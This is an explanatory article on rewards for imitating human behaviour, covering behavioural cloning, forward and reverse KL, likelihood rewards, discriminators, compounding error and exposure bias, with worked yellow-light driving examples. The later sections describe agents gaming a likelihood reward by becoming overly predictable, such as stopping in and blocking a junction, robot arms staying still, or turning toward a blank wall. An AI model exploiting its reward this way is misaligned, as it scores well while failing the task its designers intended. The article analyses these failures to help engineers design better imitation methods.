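# Rewards for imitating human behaviour: likelihood, distribution matching and adversarial training

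## Human behaviour as a probability distribution

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a skill from records of people performing it. Some methods have the agent copy the recorded actions directly. Others give it a reward, a number for each action that is higher when the behaviour looks more human by some test. The test may be a statistical model of people that assigns a probability to the agent's action, or a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from a person or from the agent. Engineers use such agents to simulate traffic, to provide partners and opponents in games, and to stand in for customers when testing chatbots.

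People in the same situation do different things, so an agent imitating them has to copy how often they do each one. Drivers' responses to yellow lights are an example. Chang, Xiang and Chou (2004), in *Interrelations between crash rates, signal yellow times, and vehicle performance characteristics*, analysed 665 drivers observed at nine Maryland intersections. Of those who were four to five seconds from the stop line when the light turned yellow, 66 stopped and 40 drove through. At three to four seconds, 33 stopped and 75 drove through, and at five to six seconds, 81 stopped and 7 drove through. Drivers further from the line were more likely to stop, but in each band some did the opposite of the majority. Traffic engineers use this variation to define the "dilemma zone". One standard definition, described by Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026) in *VISTA-DZ*, is the stretch of road where between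 10% and 90% of drivers stop.

Suppose that at some fixed distance and speed, 60% of people brake at a yellow light, 30% keep their speed and 10% accelerate. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, though 62% of the Maryland drivers stopped when they were four to five seconds away.) An agent that always brakes takes the most common human action, but it imitates human drivers badly because it never does what the other 40% do.

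How much a mismatch with human behaviour matters depends on the use. Developers of self-driving cars run their software through large numbers of randomised simulated trips and count the failures. If simulated drivers accelerate at 2% of yellow lights when real ones do so at 10%, a thousand lights contain about 20 accelerating cars instead of 100, and the estimated crash rate is wrong. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public competition for simulated road users, therefore defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. The paper points out that a low collision rate proves little, since cars that never move never collide, and that distance from the recorded path is also a poor measure, since several actions are usually realistic at once. It gives two examples of unrealistic traffic: cars that replay a recording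 look too aggressive because they don't give way to anyone, while cars that follow hand-written rules are too accommodating.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in games. If a chess program always opens with the most popular first move, a player who trains against it gets no practice against the other first moves that real opponents use.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. They had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks with an AI assistant, then had 31 language models play the customer. The models were too cooperative and too alike in style. They gave all their details up front and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. The assistant succeeded more often with them than with people, so the simulated tests overstated its performance. On a 100-point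 index of similarity to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

### States, actions and policies

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the car's speed, its distance from the line and the colour of the light. The *action* is what the agent does in that state. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single trip, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts, receives a reward after each action, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over an episode. An action with a poor immediate reward can therefore be worth taking if it leads to higher rewards later.

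The people also have a policy, in the sense that they take each action in a given state with some true frequency. These frequencies make up the human distribution, which nobody can observe directly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a car at a crossroads. The record shows a single right turn, which they call a hard label. A soft label would give the probabilities, such as 80% for one turn and 20% for the other. Human data consist almost entirely of hard labels, and exact situations seldom repeat, so any estimate of the 60/30/10 split has to pool cases that are similar but not identical.

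The meaning of the distribution also depends on what the state includes. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024) describes one driver who seldom stopped when the light changed within 70 metres of the line, and another who would slow down even at 40. So "60% brake" could mean that every driver brakes six times in ten, or that six drivers in ten always brake. These two cases look the same if each driver is observed at only one light, but they differ if a driver is observed at ten such lights. The chance of ten stops in a row is about six in a thousand in the first case and six in ten in the second. An agent whose state leaves out who is driving cannot reproduce the second case.

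Wei and colleagues had a model write a short description of each driver's past habits and gave it to a predictor, which correctly guessed whether the driver would stop or go in about 93% of cases in a driving simulator. However, accuracy only counts correct guesses. A predictor that always guesses "stop" for someone who stops nine times in ten is 90% accurate, but it gets that person's distribution wrong because it never predicts "go".

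One more definition concerns whole episodes. The *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a definition that amounts to

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here $\Pr_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$ is the chance that an agent following the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later steps count for less. Up to a constant factor, $\rho_\pi$ is a joint probability distribution over situations and responses. This matters because an agent's earlier actions determine which situations it meets. An agent might respond to yellow lights exactly as the Maryland drivers did, but approach them so that it is usually three to four seconds away when they change. It would then stop about 31%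 of the time, whereas if it were usually five to six seconds away, it would stop 92% of the time. In both cases it responds to the light as people do, but its occupancy measure matches theirs only if it also approaches the light as they do.

### Entropy and the two KL divergences

Most rewards in this field use the logarithm of a probability. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the *nat*, braking has a *log-probability* of −0.51, keeping speed −1.20 and accelerating −2.30. An event with probability 1 scores zero, and rarer events have more negative scores. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of the probabilities of successive choices into a sum, so a whole episode can be scored by adding the log-probabilities of its steps.

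*Entropy* is the average of these numbers with the sign reversed, and it measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.898 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would be zero if everybody braked and 1.099, the maximum for three actions, if people split evenly among them.

An agent might brake 90% of the time, keep its speed 8% and accelerate 2%. *Cross-entropy* averages the agent's negative log-probabilities over what people do. It is $-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$, where $p$ is the people's distribution and $q$ is the agent's, and here it equals 1.212 nats. Cross-entropy is never lower than the entropy of $p$, and the two are equal only when the distributions are identical. The difference, here 0.314 nats, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, from the people to the agent.

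KL divergence is asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions changes its value. In imitation learning, *forward KL* is the divergence from the human distribution to the policy, and *reverse KL* is the divergence in the opposite direction.

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

| Action | People | Agent | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
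|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.243 | +0.365 |
| Keep speed | 0.30 | 0.08 | +0.397 | −0.106 |
| Accelerate | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.161 | −0.032 |
| Total (from unrounded terms) | | | 0.314 | 0.227 |

The largest term in forward KL comes from the people who keep their speed, whose behaviour the agent mostly fails to reproduce. The largest term in reverse KL comes from the agent braking more often than people do. The reason, as *f-GAIL* (2020) explains, is that forward KL weights each discrepancy by how often people take the action, while reverse KL weights it by how often the agent does.

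The difference is clearer with extreme agents. An agent that always brakes has a reverse KL of only 0.511, because people brake too, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to other things that people do. An agent that matches people exactly, except that it goes into reverse one time in a hundred, has a forward KL of 0.01, which is close to perfect. Its reverse KL is infinite because no driver in the example goes into reverse.

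Both divergences are zero exactly when the policy equals the human distribution, so the choice between them would not affect the end result for an agent with enough data and a policy flexible enough to match that distribution. It matters when the agent falls short. Suppose the agent's policy can only be a single bell curve over braking force, while people brake either firmly or hardly at all. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both groups and puts its peak between them, at moderate braking that leaves the car in the middle of the junction. Reverse KL favours fitting one group and ignoring the other. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that common imitation methods often blend distinct human behaviours in this way, and they argue for reverse KL as the remedy. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to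 Adversarial Methods* (2020) also chooses reverse KL, for safety, and acknowledges that the agent may then lack the variety of the people it imitates.

That tradeoff is sensible for a robot that has to get one job done, but much worse for simulated traffic, because the developers wanted the variety.

### Three scores that go by the name of likelihood

Papers on imitating people often use the terms "maximising likelihood" and "human likelihood" for at least three different quantities. These differ in whose action is scored and which distribution is used to score it.

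The *log-probability of the human response* measures how probable a person's actual response was under the agent's policy. Behavioural cloning raises it through supervised training on recorded pairs of situation and human action. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, note that its average is minus the cross-entropy, and since the agent cannot change the entropy of the human data, raising this average amounts to lowering forward KL in the states that people visited. The Waymo challenge uses the same idea for grading. According to *ECoSim* (2026), each entrant simulates 32 possible futures for a traffic scene, the organisers build histograms of nine features from them, and the score depends on how probable the recorded future is under those histograms.

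A *likelihood reward* is the log-probability of the agent's own action under a reference model, which developers have fitted to human data and then frozen. Human actions affect the reward only through this model. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a reward of this kind to train simulated drivers. They learn by driving among copies of themselves, and a reference model of human driving supplies part of the training signal. When a likelihood reward is used alone, the most common human action earns the highest reward.

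The *density ratio* is the probability of a behaviour among people divided by its probability under the policy. It is above one when the agent does the thing too rarely and below one when the agent does it too often. Developers cannot compute it directly without knowing the human distribution, but they can estimate it with a *discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell human behaviour from the agent's. If equal numbers of human and agent decisions from the yellow light are mixed, the chance that an acceleration came from a person is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. The odds are therefore five to one, which equals the density ratio, 0.10 / 0.02. Ghasemipour and colleagues state this generally: for the best possible discriminator, the logarithm of the odds equals the logarithm of the density ratio. Because the ratio depends on the policy, a reward built on it changes as the agent changes.

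For the agent that brakes 90% of the time, with a reference model that has the human frequencies exactly right, the three scores are:

| Action | Log-probability under the agent's policy (for a person's action) | Log-probability under the reference model (for the agent's action) | Density ratio, people to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.11 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Keep speed | −2.53 | −1.20 | 3.75 |
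| Accelerate | −3.91 | −2.30 | 5.00 |

Braking scores highest in the first two columns and lowest in the last. To interpret the claim that an agent "maximises human likelihood", readers therefore need to know which column it refers to.

### Two meanings of "adversarial agent"

The word "adversarial" causes similar confusion. Ho and Ermon took it from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. In their method, the agent produces behaviour and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from recorded behaviour. The two compete during training, and a driving agent trained this way may still be considerate towards other road users.

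Safety testers also call an agent "adversarial" if it tries to make the system under test fail. A simulated driver that cuts in front of a self-driving car is adversarial in this sense, however its designers trained it. Its behaviour must also be plausible, because a crash caused by something no human driver would do is little evidence of the risk on real roads. Montali and colleagues mention both kinds of work, using "adversarial losses" for the training method and "challenging scenarios" for the tests. An agent can be adversarial in both senses if its designers use a discriminator to keep its hostile driving believable.

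An agent that has fully succeeded against its discriminator accelerates at one yellow light in ten, because people accelerate that often. A test adversary instead accelerates at a yellow light when the car under test has just begun to turn across its path.

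## Raising the probability of recorded human actions

The simplest way to make an agent act as people do is behavioural cloning, which turns imitation into a prediction problem. Engineers record people at work, cut the recordings into pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took there, and train the policy to predict the action from the state. The score is the log-probability of the human response, added up over all the pairs:

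$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i \log\pi(a_i|s_i)$$

With its sign reversed, this sum is the *log-loss*, which training lowers.

The policy is usually a neural network that outputs one number, the logit, for each action. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Training on a recorded pair raises the logit of the action the person took and lowers the others. When many drivers face the same state, the average gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the logit of action $a$ is $p(a|s)-\pi(a|s)$, the frequency with which humans take the action minus the agent's probability of taking it.

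The agent brakes at 90% of yellow lights, keeps its speed at 8% and accelerates at 2%, whereas people do so at 60%, 30% and 10%. The pushes on the three logits are therefore −0.30, +0.22 and +0.08. Adding them once changes the agent's probabilities to about 84.6%, 12.6% and 2.7%, and further steps bring them closer to the human frequencies. Although each record is a hard label for a single action, the pushes from all the records cancel out only when the agent's probabilities equal the human frequencies.

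### The divergence that cloning minimises

Since cross-entropy is entropy plus forward KL, and training cannot change the entropy of the human data, cloning minimises the forward KL averaged over $d_h$, the distribution of states that people visited:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

The same holds for whole episodes. As Cao and Xie (2026) note in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, the probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each next state. The second kind does not depend on the policy, so it drops out when the logarithms of two policies' trajectories are subtracted. Writing $P_h$ and $P_\pi$ for the distributions of episodes that people and the agent produce, and $d_h^t$ for the states people are in at step $t$,

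$$\mathrm{KL}(P_h\,\|\,P_\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^t}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

The left side compares entire episodes, but the right side involves only states that people reached, because forward KL averages over what people do. A policy that reduced the right side to zero would match people over the whole trip, including how they approach the light. The difficulties come from policies that bring the right side close to zero but not exactly to zero.

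### Averaging between two human choices

This objective produces the bell-curve agent that brakes moderately when people brake either firmly or hardly at all. Suppose a car is 30 metres from the line at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h), and the action is how hard to brake. Sixty per cent of drivers brake at around 4 m/s², which stops them in about 25 metres. The rest don't brake. Within each group, drivers differ by about 0.3 m/s². The bell curve with the highest likelihood has the mean and standard deviation of the data, which are 2.4 m/s² and about 2 m/s².

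So the agent is most likely to brake at 2.4 m/s², which nobody does. About 38% of its actions fall between 1 and 3 m/s², a range that almost no driver uses. At 2.4 m/s² the car takes 41 metres to stop and ends up in the junction, 11 metres past the line.

A narrow curve over the drivers who brake firmly would avoid this, but it would score much worse under log-loss. Each driver who did not brake would have a log-probability of about −89 (strictly a log-density, since braking force is continuous), and the average over all drivers would fall from −2.1 to about −36. The wide curve scores better because it gives every driver's action some probability.

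Many robotics engineers use a cruder version. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) describes cloning as regression, with one output action per state, and notes that such policies underfit behaviour with several distinct modes. In the braking example, the single output that minimises squared error is 2.4 m/s². The usual remedy is a more flexible policy, such as a mixture of several bell curves. Another remedy is to divide the range of braking forces into bins and predict a probability for each, so the policy can put 60% in one bin, 40% in another and none in the bins between them.

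### Compounding error

A flexible policy can still fail because it is trained only on states from recordings of people, while in use its own earlier actions determine the states it encounters. A small error takes it somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van from human steering. People rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so the network had no examples of how to get back there.

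*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how bad this can get. Suppose that each step costs at most 1, and that in the states people visit, the policy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps (the *horizon*), the policy's total cost exceeds the people's by at most $\varepsilon H^2$.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the square. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and an agent that is completely lost from then on pays for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. With one mistake per thousand steps, the expected costs are:

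| Steps in the episode | If each mistake costs one step | If the first mistake spoils the rest | Bound, $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the episode from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the cost in the third column. At 1,000 steps the bound is useless, because even an agent that failed at every step would not exceed it.

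Drivers can usually recover from a mistake, though, for example by braking harder after braking a moment late. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that some tasks reach quadratic growth, but also proves a milder bound. If a person taking over after any single mistake could finish the task at an extra cost of at most $u$, the agent's excess cost is at most $u\varepsilon H$. With $u=5$, the excess cost of the 1,000-step episode is at most 5. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *agent* reaches, though, which the recordings don't measure.

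Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data. The agent acts, a person supplies the right action for each state it reached, and the agent retrains on everything gathered so far. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) applies the idea to plasma control, where cloning errors can grow exponentially with time, and proves that a low loss on the learner's own states keeps the growth polynomial. But DAgger needs a person available to supply these actions. It also suits teaching a skill better than imitating ordinary behaviour, because drivers, for example, would have to report what they would do in situations they would never have got into.

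### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound made cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more favourable result for cloning with log-loss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it. Suppose the learner has $n$ recorded episodes and chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the people's own. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

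$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_h)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared *Hellinger distance*, $\int(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$, which is zero for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. It compares distributions over whole episodes, and episode length does not appear in the bound. With 500 million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded trips and $\delta=0.05$, the squared distance is at most 0.0046. If an evaluator gives each trip a total score between 0 and 1, the agent's average score is at most 0.07 below the people's, regardless of how many steps a trip has.

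This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of episodes. Longer episodes contain more decisions to learn from. Roughly speaking, if one rule governs all the steps, $n$ episodes provide $nH$ examples of it, and the error rate falls in proportion to $1/(nH)$. Substituting this rate into $\varepsilon H^2$ cancels one factor of $H$. The other remains only because a longer episode has more steps that can each add to the total cost, and it disappears too if that total has a fixed limit.

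The cancellation depends on the policy using the same rule at every step. If it can use a different rule at each step, the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with the horizon, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to the horizon and the factor of $H$ no longer cancels. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a worst-case error of order $|S|H^2/n$ for cloning a deterministic expert, where $|S|$ is the number of states. It also proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in $H$, even if it can query the expert during training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) likewise attributes the newer result to shared parameters and limited total cost.

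People's randomness also slows learning. According to Cao and Xie, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the learner's shortfall is of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$ if the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ if the expert's actions vary, as drivers' do at yellow lights. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of recordings. Halving the second bound takes four times as many recordings.

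The assumption most likely to fail with human data is that $\Pi$ contains the human policy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it doesn't, minimising log-loss may select a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the human policy is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to the maximum, even if some policy in $\Pi$ is within $\varepsilon^2$. The policy that best predicts single steps need not produce the best episodes. One of their examples of a class that is too narrow uses policies that depend only on the present, when the expert's choice depends on the full history. An agent has this defect if it cannot distinguish drivers who habitually stop at yellow lights from those who habitually run them.

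Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any loss that sums per-step terms incurs a factor proportional to $H$ in the worst case. A different estimator avoids this factor, but it requires solving a min-max problem, which they consider impractical.

### Steering wheels and other continuous controls

The guarantee has another limitation when actions are continuous. If a driver always turns the wheel exactly 3.1 degrees in some state and the agent turns it 3.1001, the two action distributions don't overlap, and the Hellinger distance between them is as large as it can be. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee about the agent, even though the agent may be nearly perfect.

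*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the recorded data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away exponentially fast and the expert is smooth and deterministic, if the imitator is also smooth and deterministic. The error can grow this way because the recordings may fit two different systems, where the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. An agent that did nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert.

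In simulations on a system designed to be hard, cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise from random numbers in stages, did better and improved further when it carried out four or eight actions before choosing again. Doing nothing caused larger errors at first but smaller ones than every learned policy in the long run.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning still avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough and the expert's actions stabilise the system. Ordinary human variation might help, since it puts some recoveries into the data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies: committing to several actions at once and deliberately collecting more varied demonstrations. However, Simchowitz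 and colleagues also prove that if the system may be unstable even under small disturbances, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

Dividing continuous actions into bins makes log-loss usable again. Cao and Xie show that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided the system is stable and the policy changes smoothly from state to state. More recordings do not remove this error, because the agent always executes the bin's representative action instead of the one the person chose.

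These conditions are hard to check in a real system, and practical results vary. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports a cloned driving policy that reached a low loss on held-out recordings but drove poorly once its own actions determined its observations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a comparison of six algorithms on eight robot manipulation tasks, in which learning from recorded human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods could not. The survey recommends checking whether data coverage or training choices caused a failure before blaming supervised learning itself.

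### Exposure bias in text

Language models have the same problem, which researchers call *exposure bias*. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training is behavioural cloning, because the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and training raises the log-probability of the token that a person wrote. During training, people wrote all of the preceding text, but during generation the model has written an increasing share of it.

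In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured exposure bias in GPT-2, a small language model by present standards. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each one to at most 512 tokens. At each step they compared its predictions with those of a second GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the human distribution. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, as the bound allows.

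*Perplexity*, the standard test score, is the exponential of the average log-loss on human text. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on human text (0.9997) but weakly with the error accumulated during generation (0.40).

Error accumulation also depended on how tokens were chosen. When GPT-2 always took the most probable token, it made 61% more errors than it would have if errors had not accumulated, and one continuation kept repeating the same sentence about a blockade. When it sampled tokens from a slightly flattened version of its distribution, the excess fell to 25%. Since the trained model was the same in both cases, part of the excess came from discarding the spread of the distribution it had learned.

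Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect is disputed. A 2019 study by He and colleagues had found that language models can recover from their own errors, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's milder bound applies when they can. The GPT-2 experiment also measured departures from another model, so it cannot show how far the text of today's much larger models differs from what people write.

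### What the recordings leave out

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes behavioural cloning as the basic form of imitation learning, requiring demonstrations but no interaction with an environment. Engineers need neither a traffic simulator nor a reward, and can train on recordings made years earlier for another purpose.

The log-loss covers only the recorded states. Suppose two driving policies give identical probabilities in every state that people visited, but a metre outside the lane, where there are no data, one steers back towards the road and the other steers into the ditch. Their log-loss is the same, and more recordings of careful drivers would not distinguish them. Engineers would have to let both policies drive and score the actions they take. That score cannot depend on a recorded human response, because the data contain none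 for those states.

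## Rewarding an agent for actions a human model finds likely

A likelihood reward can supply a score where the recordings run out. Engineers fit the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually by behavioural cloning, and freeze it. The agent then acts in a simulator, and after each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ it receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\log p_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)$$

With an exact reference model, the rewards at the yellow light are again −0.51 for braking, −1.20 for keeping speed and −2.30 for accelerating.

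This reward seems to fix two problems with cloning. The agent trains in the states its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover from mistakes. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require anyone to label those states by hand.

### An early use with video

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to video. Its method, VIPER, does not require a record of actions. A model learns to predict the next frame of a video, and the agent's reward is the log-probability the model assigns to the frame that the agent's action produced. One network compresses each image into a grid of discrete codes, and a second predicts those codes from the preceding frames.

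The videos showed programs, not people. For 15 tasks with simulated bodies and 7 Atari games, the researchers trained agents on the true task reward and kept the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes. For 6 robot-arm tasks, they used a motion planner to generate the videos. VIPER agents performed nearly as well as the agents in the videos on the simulated-body tasks and Atari games. On the robot-arm tasks, VIPER agents beat agents trained on the true reward, which arrives only after a long series of correct moves.

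However, Escontrela and colleagues also included a bonus for exploring in VIPER's reward, because the most probable behaviour under a model can differ greatly from the behaviour the model learned from. When they removed the bonus in tests on the simulated bodies, the agents' behaviour collapsed.

### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

Suppose an agent makes a single decision and each action $a$ has a fixed reward $r(a)$. Its expected reward is

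$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$$

The expected reward is linear in the policy. It is an average of the actions' rewards, weighted by their probabilities under the policy, so it cannot exceed the largest reward. Always taking an action with the largest reward reaches that limit, so a deterministic policy is optimal. A policy that varies its actions is also optimal only if every action it uses has the largest reward.

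Some deterministic policy is also optimal over a whole episode, which can be proved by working backwards. At the last step, the agent faces a single decision in each state, so some deterministic choice is best. Let $V(s)$ be the resulting reward. One step earlier, each action is worth its own reward plus the expected $V$ of the next state. This is again a fixed number for each action, so a deterministic choice is best there too. The same argument applies to every earlier step. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) write the total reward as the sum of $r(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$ over all states and actions, which is linear in the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$.

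The proof applies to any reward that stays fixed while the policy changes. For the likelihood reward at the yellow light, the optimal policy is to brake every time:

| Policy at the yellow light | Average reward | Entropy of the policy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 60% brake, 30% keep speed, 10% accelerate | −0.898 | 0.898 | 0 |
| Agent: 90%, 8%, 2% | −0.602 | 0.375 | 0.227 |
| Agent that always brakes | −0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

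The agent that always brakes is the worst imitator of the three and gets the highest score, well above the people it is supposed to copy. The last two columns explain why. With an exact reference model, the average reward is minus the sum of the policy's entropy and its reverse KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log p(a)]=-H(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

An agent can therefore raise its score by matching human behaviour more closely or by becoming more predictable. From the first row to the last, reverse KL rises by 0.511 but entropy falls by 0.898, so the score goes up.

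Training with this reward also immediately moves a perfect imitator away from human behaviour. For a single decision, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to an action's logit is $\pi(a)$ times the difference between that action's reward and the average. If the agent starts by matching human probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the gradients are +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, and adding them to the logits once changes the probabilities to 67.7%, 24.5% and 7.8%. Under cloning, the gradients here would all be zero.

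A different fixed reward would not help. For a single decision, the human mixture can be optimal only if all three actions earn the same reward, and then always accelerating is optimal too. Zahavy and colleagues prove that some goals, such as making behaviour as varied as possible, correspond to no fixed reward. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe the same collapse in language models, where maximising reward alone turns the model into a degenerate distribution. The usual remedy is to add an entropy term or a KL penalty, which makes the objective depend on the policy.

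There is an exception when the agent cannot tell some states apart. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that, for agents without memory, an optimal policy can be deterministic wherever the observation identifies the state, but randomness may help elsewhere. This randomness compensates for missing information, so there is no reason for it to match the spread of human behaviour.

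### Scoring language models with a frozen human model

In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for predictability in real data. They trained a small neural network on human choices in each of 25 psychological tasks, froze the networks, and used them to score language models doing the same tasks. They did not train the language models on these scores.

In the N-back test, one of the tasks, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item N places earlier. A program that always answered "non-match" had a human-likeness score of −0.249 per decision, while people whose data the network had not seen scored −0.458. GPT-5.6 Luna with no memory of earlier items answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time and scored −0.365. When the researchers gave it the full history, its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7%, which is chance, to 77.5%,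 but its human-likeness score fell to −0.472.

Memory raised the average score across tasks. Cao and colleagues separated the gain into the two parts of the formula above for the two models whose action probabilities they could estimate. Under three of the four memory designs, 76–95% of the gain came from lower entropy. Under the fourth, reverse KL got worse while the score still improved. The researchers therefore interpret the gain as greater predictability and compatibility with the human model, not as greater human-likeness.

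### Seeking out predictable states

Over an episode, the agent's score also depends on which states it enters. Suppose that driving through a busy junction as people do costs 0.898 per step on average. The reference model gives an abrupt stop in the junction a probability of 0.01. Once the car is standing still, it gives a probability of 0.98 to staying still for another step. Stopping and then waiting for 50 steps earns

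$$\log 0.01+50\log 0.98=-4.61-1.01\approx-5.6$$

An agent that drives on as people do for 50 steps earns a total reward of about −45. Even if it could take an action to which the human model assigns probability 0.6 at every step, it would earn about −26. Blocking the junction earns more than either of these policies.

The agent receives a large penalty for the abrupt stop, but only once. After that it waits, as most people would in a stationary car, so its reward stays close to zero. The likelihood reward scores each action given the current state, without accounting for how often people would be in that state. It therefore doesn't compare occupancy measures, even if the reference model is perfect.

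With a log-likelihood reward, an agent that acts exactly as people do loses, on average, the entropy of human behaviour in each state it visits. It earns more reward in states where everyone does the same thing than in states where people differ, so it gains by avoiding situations where people have real choices to make.

Robot arms trained with VIPER had this problem. Consecutive frames in the training videos were often nearly identical, so the video model gave high likelihood to an arm that stayed still, and the resulting policies rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using only every fourth frame, which made normal movement visible between images. Replacing the video model with one that made a single deterministic prediction often led agents to settle into a stationary pose.

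They also warn that when the training data contain randomness, an agent may prefer states where the model is least uncertain. A video reward makes this worse because it scores the surroundings along with the action. An agent could raise its reward by turning away from a busy road towards a blank wall, even if it acted just as people do in both places.

### The most probable sequence is untypical

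In the junction example, a sequence that almost nobody follows is more probable than a particular way of driving through. Stopping and then waiting for exactly 50 steps has a probability of $0.01\times0.98^{50}$, or 0.36%. A particular way of driving through the junction for 50 steps has a probability of around $e^{-45}$, or about 3 in $10^{20}$. Nearly everybody still drives on because there are an enormous number of ways to do so, and their probabilities add up.

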